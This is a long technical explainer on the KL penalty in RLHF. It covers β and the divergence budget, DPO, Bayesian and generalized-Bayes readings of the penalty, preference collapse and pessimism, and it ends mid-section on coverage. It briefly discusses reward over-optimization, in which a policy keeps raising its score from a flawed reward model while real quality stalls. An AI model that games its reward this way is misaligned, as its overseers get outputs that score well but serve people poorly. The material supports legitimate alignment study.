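# Should the pull toward a pretrained model weaken as human feedback accumulates?

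## What is the pull toward a pretrained model, and what would weakening it mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of response they chose. Most RLHF methods also keep the model close to an earlier version of itself by subtracting a penalty from its reward. The penalty grows as the model's outputs drift from what the earlier version would have written.

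Developers now have far more feedback than they had when the penalty came into use. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, reports that about 5,000 human comparisons were enough to change a model's style and that 60,000 were collected for summarization. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses about a million preference pairs, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Scarce feedback is only one of the reasons people give for the penalty. If it is the real reason, the penalty ought to shrink as feedback accumulates, but "shrink" can mean at least four different things.

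### From raw text to a reward

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions poorly. Lambert notes that, given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model to imitate examples of prompts paired with good responses. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, whose three-stage training process became standard.

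People often find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one, so the next stage collects comparisons. Call their number M. From these comparisons developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. The usual assumption linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

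A gap of zero means that people prefer A half the time, a gap of 1 means 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes no predicted choice. It does not change the best policy either, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Doubling every score does change the predictions, turning a 73% preference into an 88% one.

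Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. At this stage researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy's objective is

average reward − β × (KL divergence of the policy from the reference model)

The reference model, or anchor, is the earlier version that stays frozen. The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

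The phrase "pull toward a pretrained model" is slightly imprecise, because the pull is often toward a model that has already been fine-tuned. Rafailov and colleagues anchor to the supervised fine-tuned model, which Lambert describes as the most common choice, with an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint as an alternative. Ziegler and colleagues anchored their summarization runs to a plain pretrained model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. For their style tasks, they first tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books and anchored to the tuned model.

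### Measuring the drift

Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, and q(y) for the probability that the policy gives it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

with the sum running over all possible responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice the training code samples responses from the policy, looks up their log-probability under both models, and averages the difference.

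A divergence of 1 nat means that the policy gives its own typical responses about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model gives them. At 10 nats the factor is about 22,000. These factors apply to a whole response. The continuations in the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats came to about 0.4 nats per token. The divergence grows a lot when the policy writes things that the reference model would almost never write, but very little when the policy stops writing things that the reference model often writes.

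### The policy that the penalty selects

The penalized objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and write the objective out:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [p(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The bracket is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let T(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then

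J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ T)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals T, so T is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this argument, though the result is much older. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls T the "reward-tilted reference", which is another name for the reward-tilted policy. It is the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled. A response that the reference model could never produce still has zero probability, and two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds.

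Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with the rewards and reference probabilities below. At β = 2 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(0.5) = 1.65 and exp(1) = 2.72. Multiplying the reference probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 by these gives 0.600, 0.495 and 0.272, which sum to 1.366. Dividing each by that sum gives the β = 2 column. The divergence is −0.137 + 0.068 + 0.137, or about 0.07 nats.

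| | Reward | Reference model | Tilted, β = 2 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.59 |
| Divergence K (nats) | | 0 | 0.07 | 1.06 |

At the higher β, the policy's most likely response is still A, as in the reference model. At the lower β, a quarter of the higher value, C has gone from one response in ten to two in three, and the divergence is about sixteen times as large.

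### A price and a budget

The last row of the table is the divergence budget K, the divergence in nats that a policy reaches or is allowed to reach. A developer can set β and see what K results, or set K and see what β results. In theory, both methods give the same family of policies. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that maximizing reward under a hard limit on the divergence yields the same tilted policy, with β set so that the policy's divergence equals the limit.

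A proposition in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that, for a given reward model and reference model, K never falls as the tilt 1/β increases. K rises at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, while average reward rises at a rate equal to that variance. At the optimum, average reward therefore increases with K at a rate of exactly β units per nat.

A simple bound on K follows from the fact that the tilted policy is optimal. Staying at the reference model costs no penalty, so the tilted policy must do at least as well as that even after paying its own penalty. Its reward gain is therefore at least βK, or

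K ≤ (reward gain) / β

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) use this bound in *Style-Debiased DPO*, a paper on updating a model's factual knowledge. In the three-response example, the bound is 0.13 nats at β = 2 and 2.17 nats at β = 0.5, roughly double the policy's actual divergence in each case.

That factor of two is no accident. Suppose that the rewards of responses sampled from the reference model follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal curve by exp(r/β) gives another normal curve with the same width, moved to the right by σ²/β. That shift is the reward gain. The KL divergence between two normal curves of equal width is the squared shift over 2σ². Hence

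gain = σ²/β and K = σ²/(2β²)

which makes K exactly half of the bound. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*: for jointly normal rewards, the divergence between two tilted distributions is half the variance of the difference between their rewards. Setting one reward to a constant and the other to r/β recovers the formula for K.

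Eliminating β gives gain = σ√(2K). Under the normal assumption, no policy with budget K can gain more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same expression as an upper bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They frame the whole problem in terms of K and ask how large a budget M comparisons can support. Because the gain grows with the square root of K, doubling it takes four times as many nats.

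These formulas are a guide to small and moderate divergences but become less reliable at larger ones. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, they predict a divergence of 50 nats and an average score ten standard deviations above the reference model's. No real reward model has scores that stay normally distributed that far into the tail, and we could never check whether they do by sampling from the reference model.

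### Why a fixed β does not fix K

K depends on the ratio σ/β. If the spread of the reward model's scores doubles and β stays the same, the best policy moves four times as far. In the three-response example, doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 while leaving β at 2 raises the divergence from 0.07 to 0.30 nats.

Suppose a developer retrains a reward model on ten times as many comparisons. The new model may separate good responses from bad ones more sharply, which widens the spread of rewards, σ, and weakens the pull even though β is unchanged. If the old model had overfitted a small data set and produced extreme scores, retraining could instead narrow σ and strengthen the pull. A constant β of 0.1 therefore doesn't show that the policy stayed equally close to its anchor as the data grew. Rescaling the reward model to a standard spread removes most of this problem, but at a single β the policy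 still moves further from its anchor, measured in nats, on prompts where the rewards vary more.

A second gap between β and K arises because the formulas describe the optimum, while a real training run may stop short of it or, as Yamamoto and Kawahara warn, overshoot it when training goes on too long. Ziegler and colleagues could measure the shortfall in one experiment, where a known sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They estimated the best achievable reward at each divergence by sampling from the reference model and reweighting by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, the length of their main runs, the policy's reward was still well below that estimate, and longer training closed most of the difference.

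They had also met the problem in a plainer form. They rescaled each reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples, so scale was under control. Even so, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences under the same β, which made the resulting models hard to compare. Their answer was to pick a target for K and let β float. At each update a controller computes the relative error,

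error = (current KL − target KL) / target KL

clips it to between −0.2 and +0.2, and multiplies β by (1 + 0.1 × error). With a target of 10 nats and a policy at 15, the raw error of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and β rises by 2%. With the policy at 9 nats, β falls by 1%. Because of the clipping, β needs about 35 updates in a row to double, so the pull tightens and loosens gradually.

Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. They tried several amounts of human data on both tasks, but report the same target for each task whatever the amount of data. Policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons performed about equally well. For summarization, they dropped the controller and used a constant β of 0.1 on one data set and 0.03 on the other. Later practice has mostly followed that choice. Lambert describes a return to small static coefficients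 and, in many newer recipes, no penalty at all.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, keeps the same objective but skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It solves the tilted-policy formula for the reward. If the best policy is the reference model times exp(r/β), rescaled, then the reward equals β · log(policy/reference) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The probability of each human choice can then be written in terms of the policy and the reference model alone, and training fits this formula directly to the comparisons. The coefficient β still sets the strength of the pull toward the reference model. To express a 73% preference, the policy has to shift the log-odds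 of the two responses by 1/β relative to the reference model, which is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 10 nats at β = 0.1.

### Four ways to weaken the pull

The most literal way to weaken the pull is to lower β, which reduces the penalty on each nat of divergence from the pretrained model. How far the policy then moves depends on the spread of the rewards, σ, and on how long training runs. If σ halves along with β, the optimal policy does not change.

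Raising K weakens the pull more directly. The developer raises the limit on the policy's distance from the reference model, for example from 10 nats to 20, and β takes whatever value achieves that. Claims about how far a policy can safely move are about K, while claims about how much weight a piece of evidence deserves against a prior belief are closer to claims about β. When the reward model changes, the same β can correspond to a different K.

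A developer can also leave both numbers alone and move the anchor. In a reference reset, the developer replaces the reference model with the current policy. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one recipe, ProRL, that does this periodically. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero but leaves the policy just as far from the original model. Suppose a developer trains the three-response policy to its optimum at β = 2, makes the result the new reference, and repeats with the same rewards. Each round multiplies the probabilities by another exp(r/2), so after four rounds the policy is exactly the one in the β = 0.5 column, 1.06 nats from the original model. No single round registers more than 0.08 nats, so someone who read only the training logs would see a constant coefficient and a small, steady divergence.

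Finally, a developer can drop the penalty, which is not quite the same as using a very small β. With no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which in the example means always answering C, 2.3 nats from the reference. If several responses tie for the top score, as happens when the reward is simply pass or fail, every mixture of them is equally optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that any positive β selects one tilted distribution. As β shrinks toward zero, that distribution approaches the reference model restricted to the passing responses, so even a tiny penalty preserves the reference model's relative odds among them. In practice, a policy trained without a penalty still starts from the reference model and takes a finite number of steps, so it need not end up near an optimum.

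### What the anchor is for

Papers tend to give several reasons for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to preserve some randomness in the outputs, keep the policy where the reward model's scores were valid, and maintain coherence and topicality, which they had not asked their labellers to judge. Rafailov and colleagues cite the accuracy of the reward model and the diversity of the responses. Liu and colleagues cite stable training and not overfitting the reward. Most of these reasons fall under three broader defences.

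One interpretation is that the reference model is a statistical prior, a summary of what good text looks like before anyone has compared two responses, and the penalty sets how much weight that prior has against the comparisons. This interpretation has an exact Bayesian form. Another is that the penalty protects abilities the model already has. The comparisons never test most of these abilities, so training could erode them without any loss of reward. The last interpretation is that the penalty guards against over-optimization, in which a policy keeps raising its score from a flawed reward model while the quality that people care about stalls or falls.

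## Does Bayesian reasoning say that the pretrained model should count for less?

If the pretrained model is a statistical prior, the argument for weakening the pull takes only a few lines. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. Each observation then multiplies that probability by its likelihood, the chance of seeing that observation if the hypothesis is true. For M independent observations,

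posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) × P(d₁ | h) × P(d₂ | h) × … × P(d_M | h)

The likelihood has M factors and the prior has one. Taking logarithms and dividing by M gives

(1/M) log posterior = average log-likelihood + (1/M) log prior + a constant

So the prior acts like a penalty with a coefficient of 1/M, where M is the number of comparisons, and ten times as much data should cut that coefficient to a tenth. If β were this coefficient, going from 5,000 comparisons to a million would divide it by 200.

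Estimating a single number shows the same fading. Suppose the prior for the number is a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each of m measurements adds independent noise with variance 4. The posterior mean is then w times the average measurement, with

w = m / (m + 4)

After one measurement the prior still has 80% of the weight. After 16 it has 20%, and after 400 about 1%.

The same pattern holds much more generally. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, review the standard result, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. When the statistical model is correct and some regularity conditions hold, the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the estimate that best fits the data, with a width that does not depend on the prior. When the model is wrong, the posterior usually settles on the available hypothesis with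 the smallest KL divergence from the truth, so the prior fades in that case too.

### One piece of evidence, however many labels

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave the best-known Bayesian reading of the penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They use the pretrained model p as the reference model and point out that the reward-tilted policy, p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, has the same form as Bayes' rule, with p as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Training the policy then amounts to variational inference, the search for a manageable distribution as close as possible to a posterior that nobody can compute directly.

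The likelihood in this version of Bayes' rule is odd, though. To derive it, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, shifts the rewards so that they are never positive. He then imagines a yes-or-no event, "this response is optimal", with probability exp(r(y)). Conditioning the reference model on that event gives p(y) exp(r(y)), and dividing r by β restores the coefficient. In his example, r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, so the posterior is the pretrained model's distribution over texts, given that they are inoffensive.

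That is one event and one factor. Developers use the M comparisons earlier, to fit the reward model. More comparisons can make r more accurate, but the formula contains a single factor of exp(r/β) whether the reward model was fitted to 5,000 comparisons or a million.

A developer could add factors by requiring k independent judges to approve the same response. The evidence would become exp(k·r), which has the same effect as dividing β by k. Suppose that 90% of judges would approve one text and 50% would approve another. Conditioning on one approval multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 1.8, and conditioning on ten approvals multiplies them by about 357. But the developer chooses k based on how strict they want to be, regardless of how many comparisons anyone collected.

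The reference model is also the wrong kind of "prior", because it is a distribution over responses. Comparisons are evidence about what people want, so an ordinary Bayesian analysis would put the prior on reward functions and narrow it as comparisons came in. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.6, that is how often the model writes the response, not how confident anyone is that people like it.

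The three-response example in the previous section shows the difference. It treated the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 as exactly right, as they would be with unlimited feedback. At β = 2 the policy's most likely response was still A, the worst of the three, because the reference model favoured it. An ordinary prior would have lost its influence well before that point, but the reference model keeps its full influence on the tilted policy at any fixed β, however large M becomes.

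Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the Bayesian perspective offers "limited guidance for design choices in RLHF experiments such as hyperparameter selection", and β is one of those hyperparameters. Korbak later describes alignment as a series of updates in which each posterior becomes the next prior. That is a reason to move the anchor between rounds, but it doesn't determine β.

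### What better data do to K by themselves

Extra feedback can still change how far the policy moves, because it changes the rewards. Suppose that, among responses sampled from the reference model, true reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each response receives m ratings, each equal to its true reward plus independent noise with variance 4. The developer uses β = 0.25 for every value of m.

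A careful developer scores each response with its posterior mean, which is w times its average rating. The average ratings have variance 1 + 4/m, or 1/w, so the posterior means have variance w² × 1/w = w. The scores therefore bunch together near zero when there are few ratings and spread out as ratings accumulate. With σ² = w, the formula K = σ²/(2β²) from the previous section gives K = 8w.

Another developer uses the raw averages as rewards. These rewards have a variance of 1/w, so K = 8/w. Noise spreads them most widely when there is the least data. Rescaling the rewards to a variance of 1, as the early OpenAI experiments did, fixes K at 8.

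| Ratings per response, m | 1 | 4 | 16 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the ratings, w | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| K with posterior means (nats) | 1.6 | 4 | 6.4 | 8 |
| K with raw averages (nats) | 40 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| K with rescaled scores (nats) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With posterior means, the budget quadruples between 1 and 16 ratings although β never changes, so the reward already includes the weakening implied by the Bayesian argument. With raw averages, the same β moves the policy *closer* to its anchor as feedback accumulates.

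Lowering β on top of calibrated rewards can therefore count the same data twice. If the careful developer reaches 16 ratings and halves β to 0.125 because there is more feedback, K rises from 6.4 to 25.6 nats and the gain in true reward doubles from 3.2 to 6.4. But if the right penalty is 0.25 per nat of divergence, as the developer originally judged, the total penalty is also 6.4, and the policy is no better than the reference model.

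In this example, moving away from the pretrained model does no harm, and more divergence always increases true reward. With one rating per response, using raw averages raises true reward by 4, although the estimated gain is 20. Using posterior means raises it by only 0.8, because the policy moves much less. The 40-nat policy is a mistake only if divergence does real harm, and the number of ratings doesn't show how much harm it does.

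### A correct posterior needs no penalty

Now suppose that the developer wants only the highest average true reward, on a scale that already allows for any dislike of risk. Suppose also that the posterior is correct: the prior matches how rewards vary, the noise model matches how people rate, and both cover every response the policy might write. Call the data D. The expected true reward of a policy q is then

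E[ Σ q(y) r(y) | D ] = Σ q(y) E[ r(y) | D ]

The right-hand side depends on the data only through the posterior means. The best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest posterior mean, and adding a penalty cannot raise the expected reward. This argument does not depend on M, so it applies to ten comparisons as much as to ten million.

When data are scarce, the posterior means are already close to the prior, so choosing by them without an anchor to the pretrained model is less reckless than it may sound. Suppose one response has a single rating of 4 and another has 16 ratings that average 2. The first has the higher raw average, but the posterior means are 0.8 and 1.6, so the careful developer picks the second.

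Information in the pretrained model belongs in this calculation too. Korbak argues that ordinary text reveals a good deal about people's preferences, and it would be strange to ignore that. Suppose that more probable text tends to be better, so that before any ratings the developer expects a response's reward to be c · log p(y), give or take a normal error with variance 1. After m ratings the posterior mean is

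w · (average rating) + (1 − w) · c · log p(y)

Dividing by w does not change which response comes out on top, and gives

(average rating) + (4c/m) · log p(y)

Here the pretrained model does act as a prior on what people want, and its coefficient falls as 1/m, so this version of the argument for weakening its pull works.

It supports only part of the usual penalty, however. The KL penalty splits into two terms:

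−β · KL(q ‖ p) = β · (average of log p(y)) + β · (entropy of q)

The average is taken over the policy's own responses, and entropy measures how spread out those responses are. Beliefs about reward can justify the log p term but not the entropy term, because a developer who knew the rewards perfectly and cared only about the average reward would have no reason to spread the policy out. In this calculation, the log p term is part of the best estimate of the reward, so a developer who had already included it in that estimate would count it twice by adding it again as a penalty.

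Defending the full penalty on Bayesian grounds therefore requires dropping one of the assumptions. The developer may have a single estimate of the reward instead of a posterior, the model behind the posterior may be wrong, or the developer may want something besides high average reward.

### When the reward model is only a best guess

An ordinary reward model returns one score for a response, with no indication of how much evidence lies behind it. A β that is higher than it would otherwise be can make up for the missing shrinkage. To reproduce the careful developer's policy from raw averages, someone would need

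β = 0.25 × (1 + 4/m)

which is 1.25 with one rating per response, 0.5 with four and 0.31 with sixteen. With rescaled scores the required values are 0.56, 0.35 and 0.28. In both cases β should fall as feedback accumulates.

However, β falls toward 0.25 rather than zero. Going from 16 ratings to an unlimited number justifies cutting β by a fifth for raw averages and by about a tenth for rescaled scores, whereas the 1/M rule would cut it to zero. The part of β that falls corrects for noise, and the remaining 0.25 reflects whatever reason the developer had for penalizing divergence from the pretrained model.

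Real reward models probably sit somewhere between the posterior means and the raw averages. Developers usually fit them by maximum likelihood, which doesn't shrink the estimates by itself, but they often stop training early, which can. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) did so in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* to limit over-optimization. A network also generalizes across responses, so a comparison between two recipes affects its scores for other recipes. The effective number of ratings varies by response, and may stay close to zero for responses unlike any the annotators saw. A single β can't correct for all of these differences.

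### When the model of the data is wrong

Bayesian updating counts every observation at full value because it trusts the assumed model of how the data arose. For human comparisons that model is usually Bradley-Terry with independent judgments, and it can fail in obvious ways, for example when the raters share a bias. Generalized Bayes deals with a doubtful model by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

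posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) × (likelihood of all the data under h)^η

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. At η = 0.4, 100 observations count as much as 40 normally would.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use a coin to show why this might help. A statistician considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8, and starts with even odds. The coin is actually fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of 0.8. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With η = 0.4, the odds would be 256 to one, which is much lower but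 still too high.

Their main experiments concern regression. In the simplest, they toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The best prediction of y is always zero, and the statistical model allows that prediction. The model's only false assumption is that the noise has the same size everywhere. Yet with 100 data points and polynomials of up to degree 50 to choose from, standard Bayes fits wiggly curves to the noise and predicts badly.

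The larger experiments use up to 50 or 100 predictors, of which only four matter. Standard Bayes does very well when the noise assumption is right. If the assumption is wrong, it recovers only at very large sample sizes, and it needs more data with 100 predictors than with 50. In this setting, a developer who reduced the influence of the prior on schedule would have reduced it much too early.

Grünwald and van Ommen propose an algorithm, SafeBayes, to choose η from the data. For each candidate η, it goes through the data in order. At each point, it computes the posterior from the earlier points and records the expected loss from predicting the new point with a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss. The usual Bayesian score instead averages the predictions of all the hypotheses before measuring the loss. When the model is wrong, that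 average can predict well even though each hypothesis predicts poorly, so using the usual score tends to give an η close to 1, which doesn't fix the problem.

SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 in the polynomial example and predicted well there. In the larger experiments it needed about twice as much data under the wrong model as under the right one, as one would hope when half the points carry almost no information. The two authors also prove that for ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients, predicting with a learning rate of η is the same as raising the prior to the power 1/η. With an η of 0.4, the prior counts 2.5 times as much.

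Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen", and when they wrote, it was an open question whether real data cause the same trouble. *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) reports that SafeBayes chose an η below 1 on every real-world network tested. This is weaker evidence of trouble than it looks, because Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes usually chose 1/2 or 1/4 in ridge regression even when both the model and the prior were correct.

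Applying this to the ratings example slows the fading but doesn't stop it. Setting η = 0.4 is equivalent to assuming a noise variance of 10 instead of the developer's 4. The weights on 1, 4 and 16 ratings become 0.09, 0.29 and 0.62, and K becomes 0.3, 1.3 and 3.8 nats, so the budget starts lower than before but still grows. To stop it from growing, η would have to shrink about as fast as the data accumulate.

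There is also a question of what the extra caution should apply to. In generalized Bayes the prior is over the parameters of the model that explains the data, which in RLHF is the reward model. The natural response to a doubtful Bradley-Terry model is to regularize the reward model more strongly. Raising β is a substitute for someone who can't retrain it. (A prior over the policy's own weights is another matter, and elastic weight consolidation, a method against forgetting, uses one.)

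In large samples the choice of η may hardly matter for predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that predictions under any η in a fixed positive range converge to those of the best-fitting parameters. In a simulation they varied η from 0.01 to 100 and found that prediction quality barely changed over a wide range. The choice mattered more in small samples, and in one example with yes-or-no data it still mattered at 100 observations. The theorem also applies when the model is wrong, but the best-fitting parameters may then predict poorly. McLatchie and colleagues say that down-weighting the likelihood does not fix the resulting miscalibration.

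The theorem assumes that the posterior concentrates around the best available parameters. In the regression experiments it concentrated far too slowly, so their results don't contradict the theorem. Reward models are neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions, and McLatchie and colleagues say it is unclear how their results apply to such models. So nobody can say with confidence whether a million comparisons is a large enough sample for the theorem to apply to a reward model.

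Developers also can't simply estimate the right η from their data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that if predictions barely depend on η, predictive performance carries almost no information about it. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) studies a proposed method that compares the data with data simulated from the fitted model. It proves that in a standard linear model with known noise, this test gives exactly the same p-value for every η. Wu and Martin compared four other methods, including SafeBayes. The method that tunes η until the stated error margins have the right coverage came closest to achieving that coverage, but in some examples the model was too wrong for any method to compensate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) repeats that conclusion and proposes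 another method.

### When one best answer is not enough

The remaining reason for a penalty is to prevent distribution collapse, and it does not depend on uncertainty. Korbak and colleagues use the term for the result of maximizing reward alone, a policy that writes only top-scoring text. They cite work on translation, summarization, story generation and other tasks in which models trained this way became repetitive and less fluent. They also stress that a perfect reward model would not prevent the collapse. Even if the top-scoring text really is the best, a developer may want the model to write other text too.

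They concede that a single best output might be enough for tasks such as translation and summarization, but argue that a full distribution is still useful there because it shows how uncertain the model is.

Someone who wants varied outputs thus has a reason for a positive β at every M. Whether the KL penalty delivers the *right* variety is less clear. Xiao and colleagues start from a prompt with two answers, of which 51% of people prefer the first. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives that answer. With one, the odds between the two answers are

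policy odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

If the policy should give each answer as often as people prefer it, this formula works when β = 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. With the same reference model, the answer preferred 51% of the time appears 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. Under the 1/M rule, a developer who collected increasingly accurate evidence of a nearly even split would therefore end up with a model that gives the same answer almost every time.

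Reference models seldom give competing answers equal probability. Suppose 70% of people prefer a certain answer on each of two prompts, and the policy should match that rate. At β = 1, if the reference model gives the preferred answer 10% of the time on the first prompt and 90% on the second, the policy gives it 21% and 95% of the time, respectively. Lowering β to 0.28 raises the first figure to 70% but pushes the second above 99%. No single β produces 70% on both prompts, even with a perfect reward model.

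Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. When the reference model almost never gives one of the answers, the policy almost never does either, and the minority view disappears. They attribute this to the reference model rather than to a lack of labels. On pairs of responses sampled from their models, the reference model's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

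Some of that imbalance may be less worrying than it sounds. The probability of a whole response shrinks with every added token, so a short response can be far more probable than a long one that expresses the same opinion. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the explanation. A model can also express a view in thousands of wordings, so a lopsided ratio between two of them is weak evidence of how often it expresses the view overall.

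They propose dropping the reference model and rewarding entropy directly. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the Bradley-Terry preference odds exactly. When they tried this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the output was mostly meaningless. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was about 2,300, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. The reward model had never learned to score gibberish, and the KL penalty had kept the policy from producing it.

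So they brought the reference model back in a smaller role. In the revised method, responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model receive only the entropy reward, and the KL penalty applies to the rest. The reference model still determines what counts as natural text but no longer influences the choice among natural answers. At β = 1, the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The method came closer to its goal of matching the reward model, but these figures don't show whether users would prefer the result.

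With pass-or-fail rewards, the right β may depend little on the amount of feedback. Suppose a developer with an error-free checker wants 90% of responses to pass. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, β must be 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. The difference comes entirely from the quality of the reference model.

In theory, even a tiny β preserves the reference model's relative odds among passing responses, but a small experiment in the same paper shows how this can fail in practice. The responses are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can copy the first token into the last position only by repeating it throughout. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability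 on the three sequences that do this. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one of them, 0-0-0. Restricting the reference model to passing sequences would have given about half the probability to the six with a different middle token, which the policy almost never produces.

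## How does learning theory tie the penalty to the amount and coverage of feedback?

The careful developer in the ratings example needed no penalty because they had a correct prior over rewards. Learning theory doesn't assume such a prior. Theorists ask how badly a training method can do in the worst case, whatever people prefer, and how fast that worst case improves as M grows. In this setting, a penalty can keep the policy from relying on reward estimates based on too few labels, and there is less need for this as data accumulates.

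### Distrusting estimates that rest on few labels

Theorists call this approach pessimism. Each response gets a score below its estimated reward, and the gap is wider where labels are scarce:

pessimistic score = average rating − margin

The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of ratings for that response. Suppose it is exactly 1/√m. After subtracting the margin, a response with 100 ratings and an average of 0.6 has a score of 0.5, while one with four ratings and an average of 0.8 has a score of only 0.3, so the developer picks the first. If both collect sixteen times as many ratings and their averages hold, the scores become 0.575 and 0.675, and the developer picks the second.

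Pessimism differs from the posterior mean, which pulls an estimate based on few labels toward the average response. Pessimism pushes the estimate lower than that. A Bayesian with a correct prior would lose a little reward on average by using it, but it gives the developer a guarantee. Suppose every estimate lies within its margin of the truth. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic score, and its true reward is at least that score. Any alternative's pessimistic score is at most two margins below its true reward. So the chosen policy does nearly as well as any alternative that the labels cover well, even if other responses have no labels.

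Zhu, Jordan and Jiao brought pessimism to RLHF in 2023. They studied a simplified policy built from a fixed list of features, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The error of standard RLHF and DPO depended on how well the labels covered every policy that training might choose, while the error of a pessimistic version depended only on how well they covered the policy to be matched, and fell like 1/√M. The margins used for pessimism rely on the simplified form, and nobody can compute them faithfully for a large language model.

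### The coverage coefficient

Most of this theory assumes that annotators compare responses sampled from the reference model. A response that the reference model seldom writes then has few labels. For a policy q and a reference model p, Huang and colleagues measure the mismatch with a coverage coefficient,

C = average of q(y)/p(y) over the policy's own responses = Σ q(y)² / p(y)

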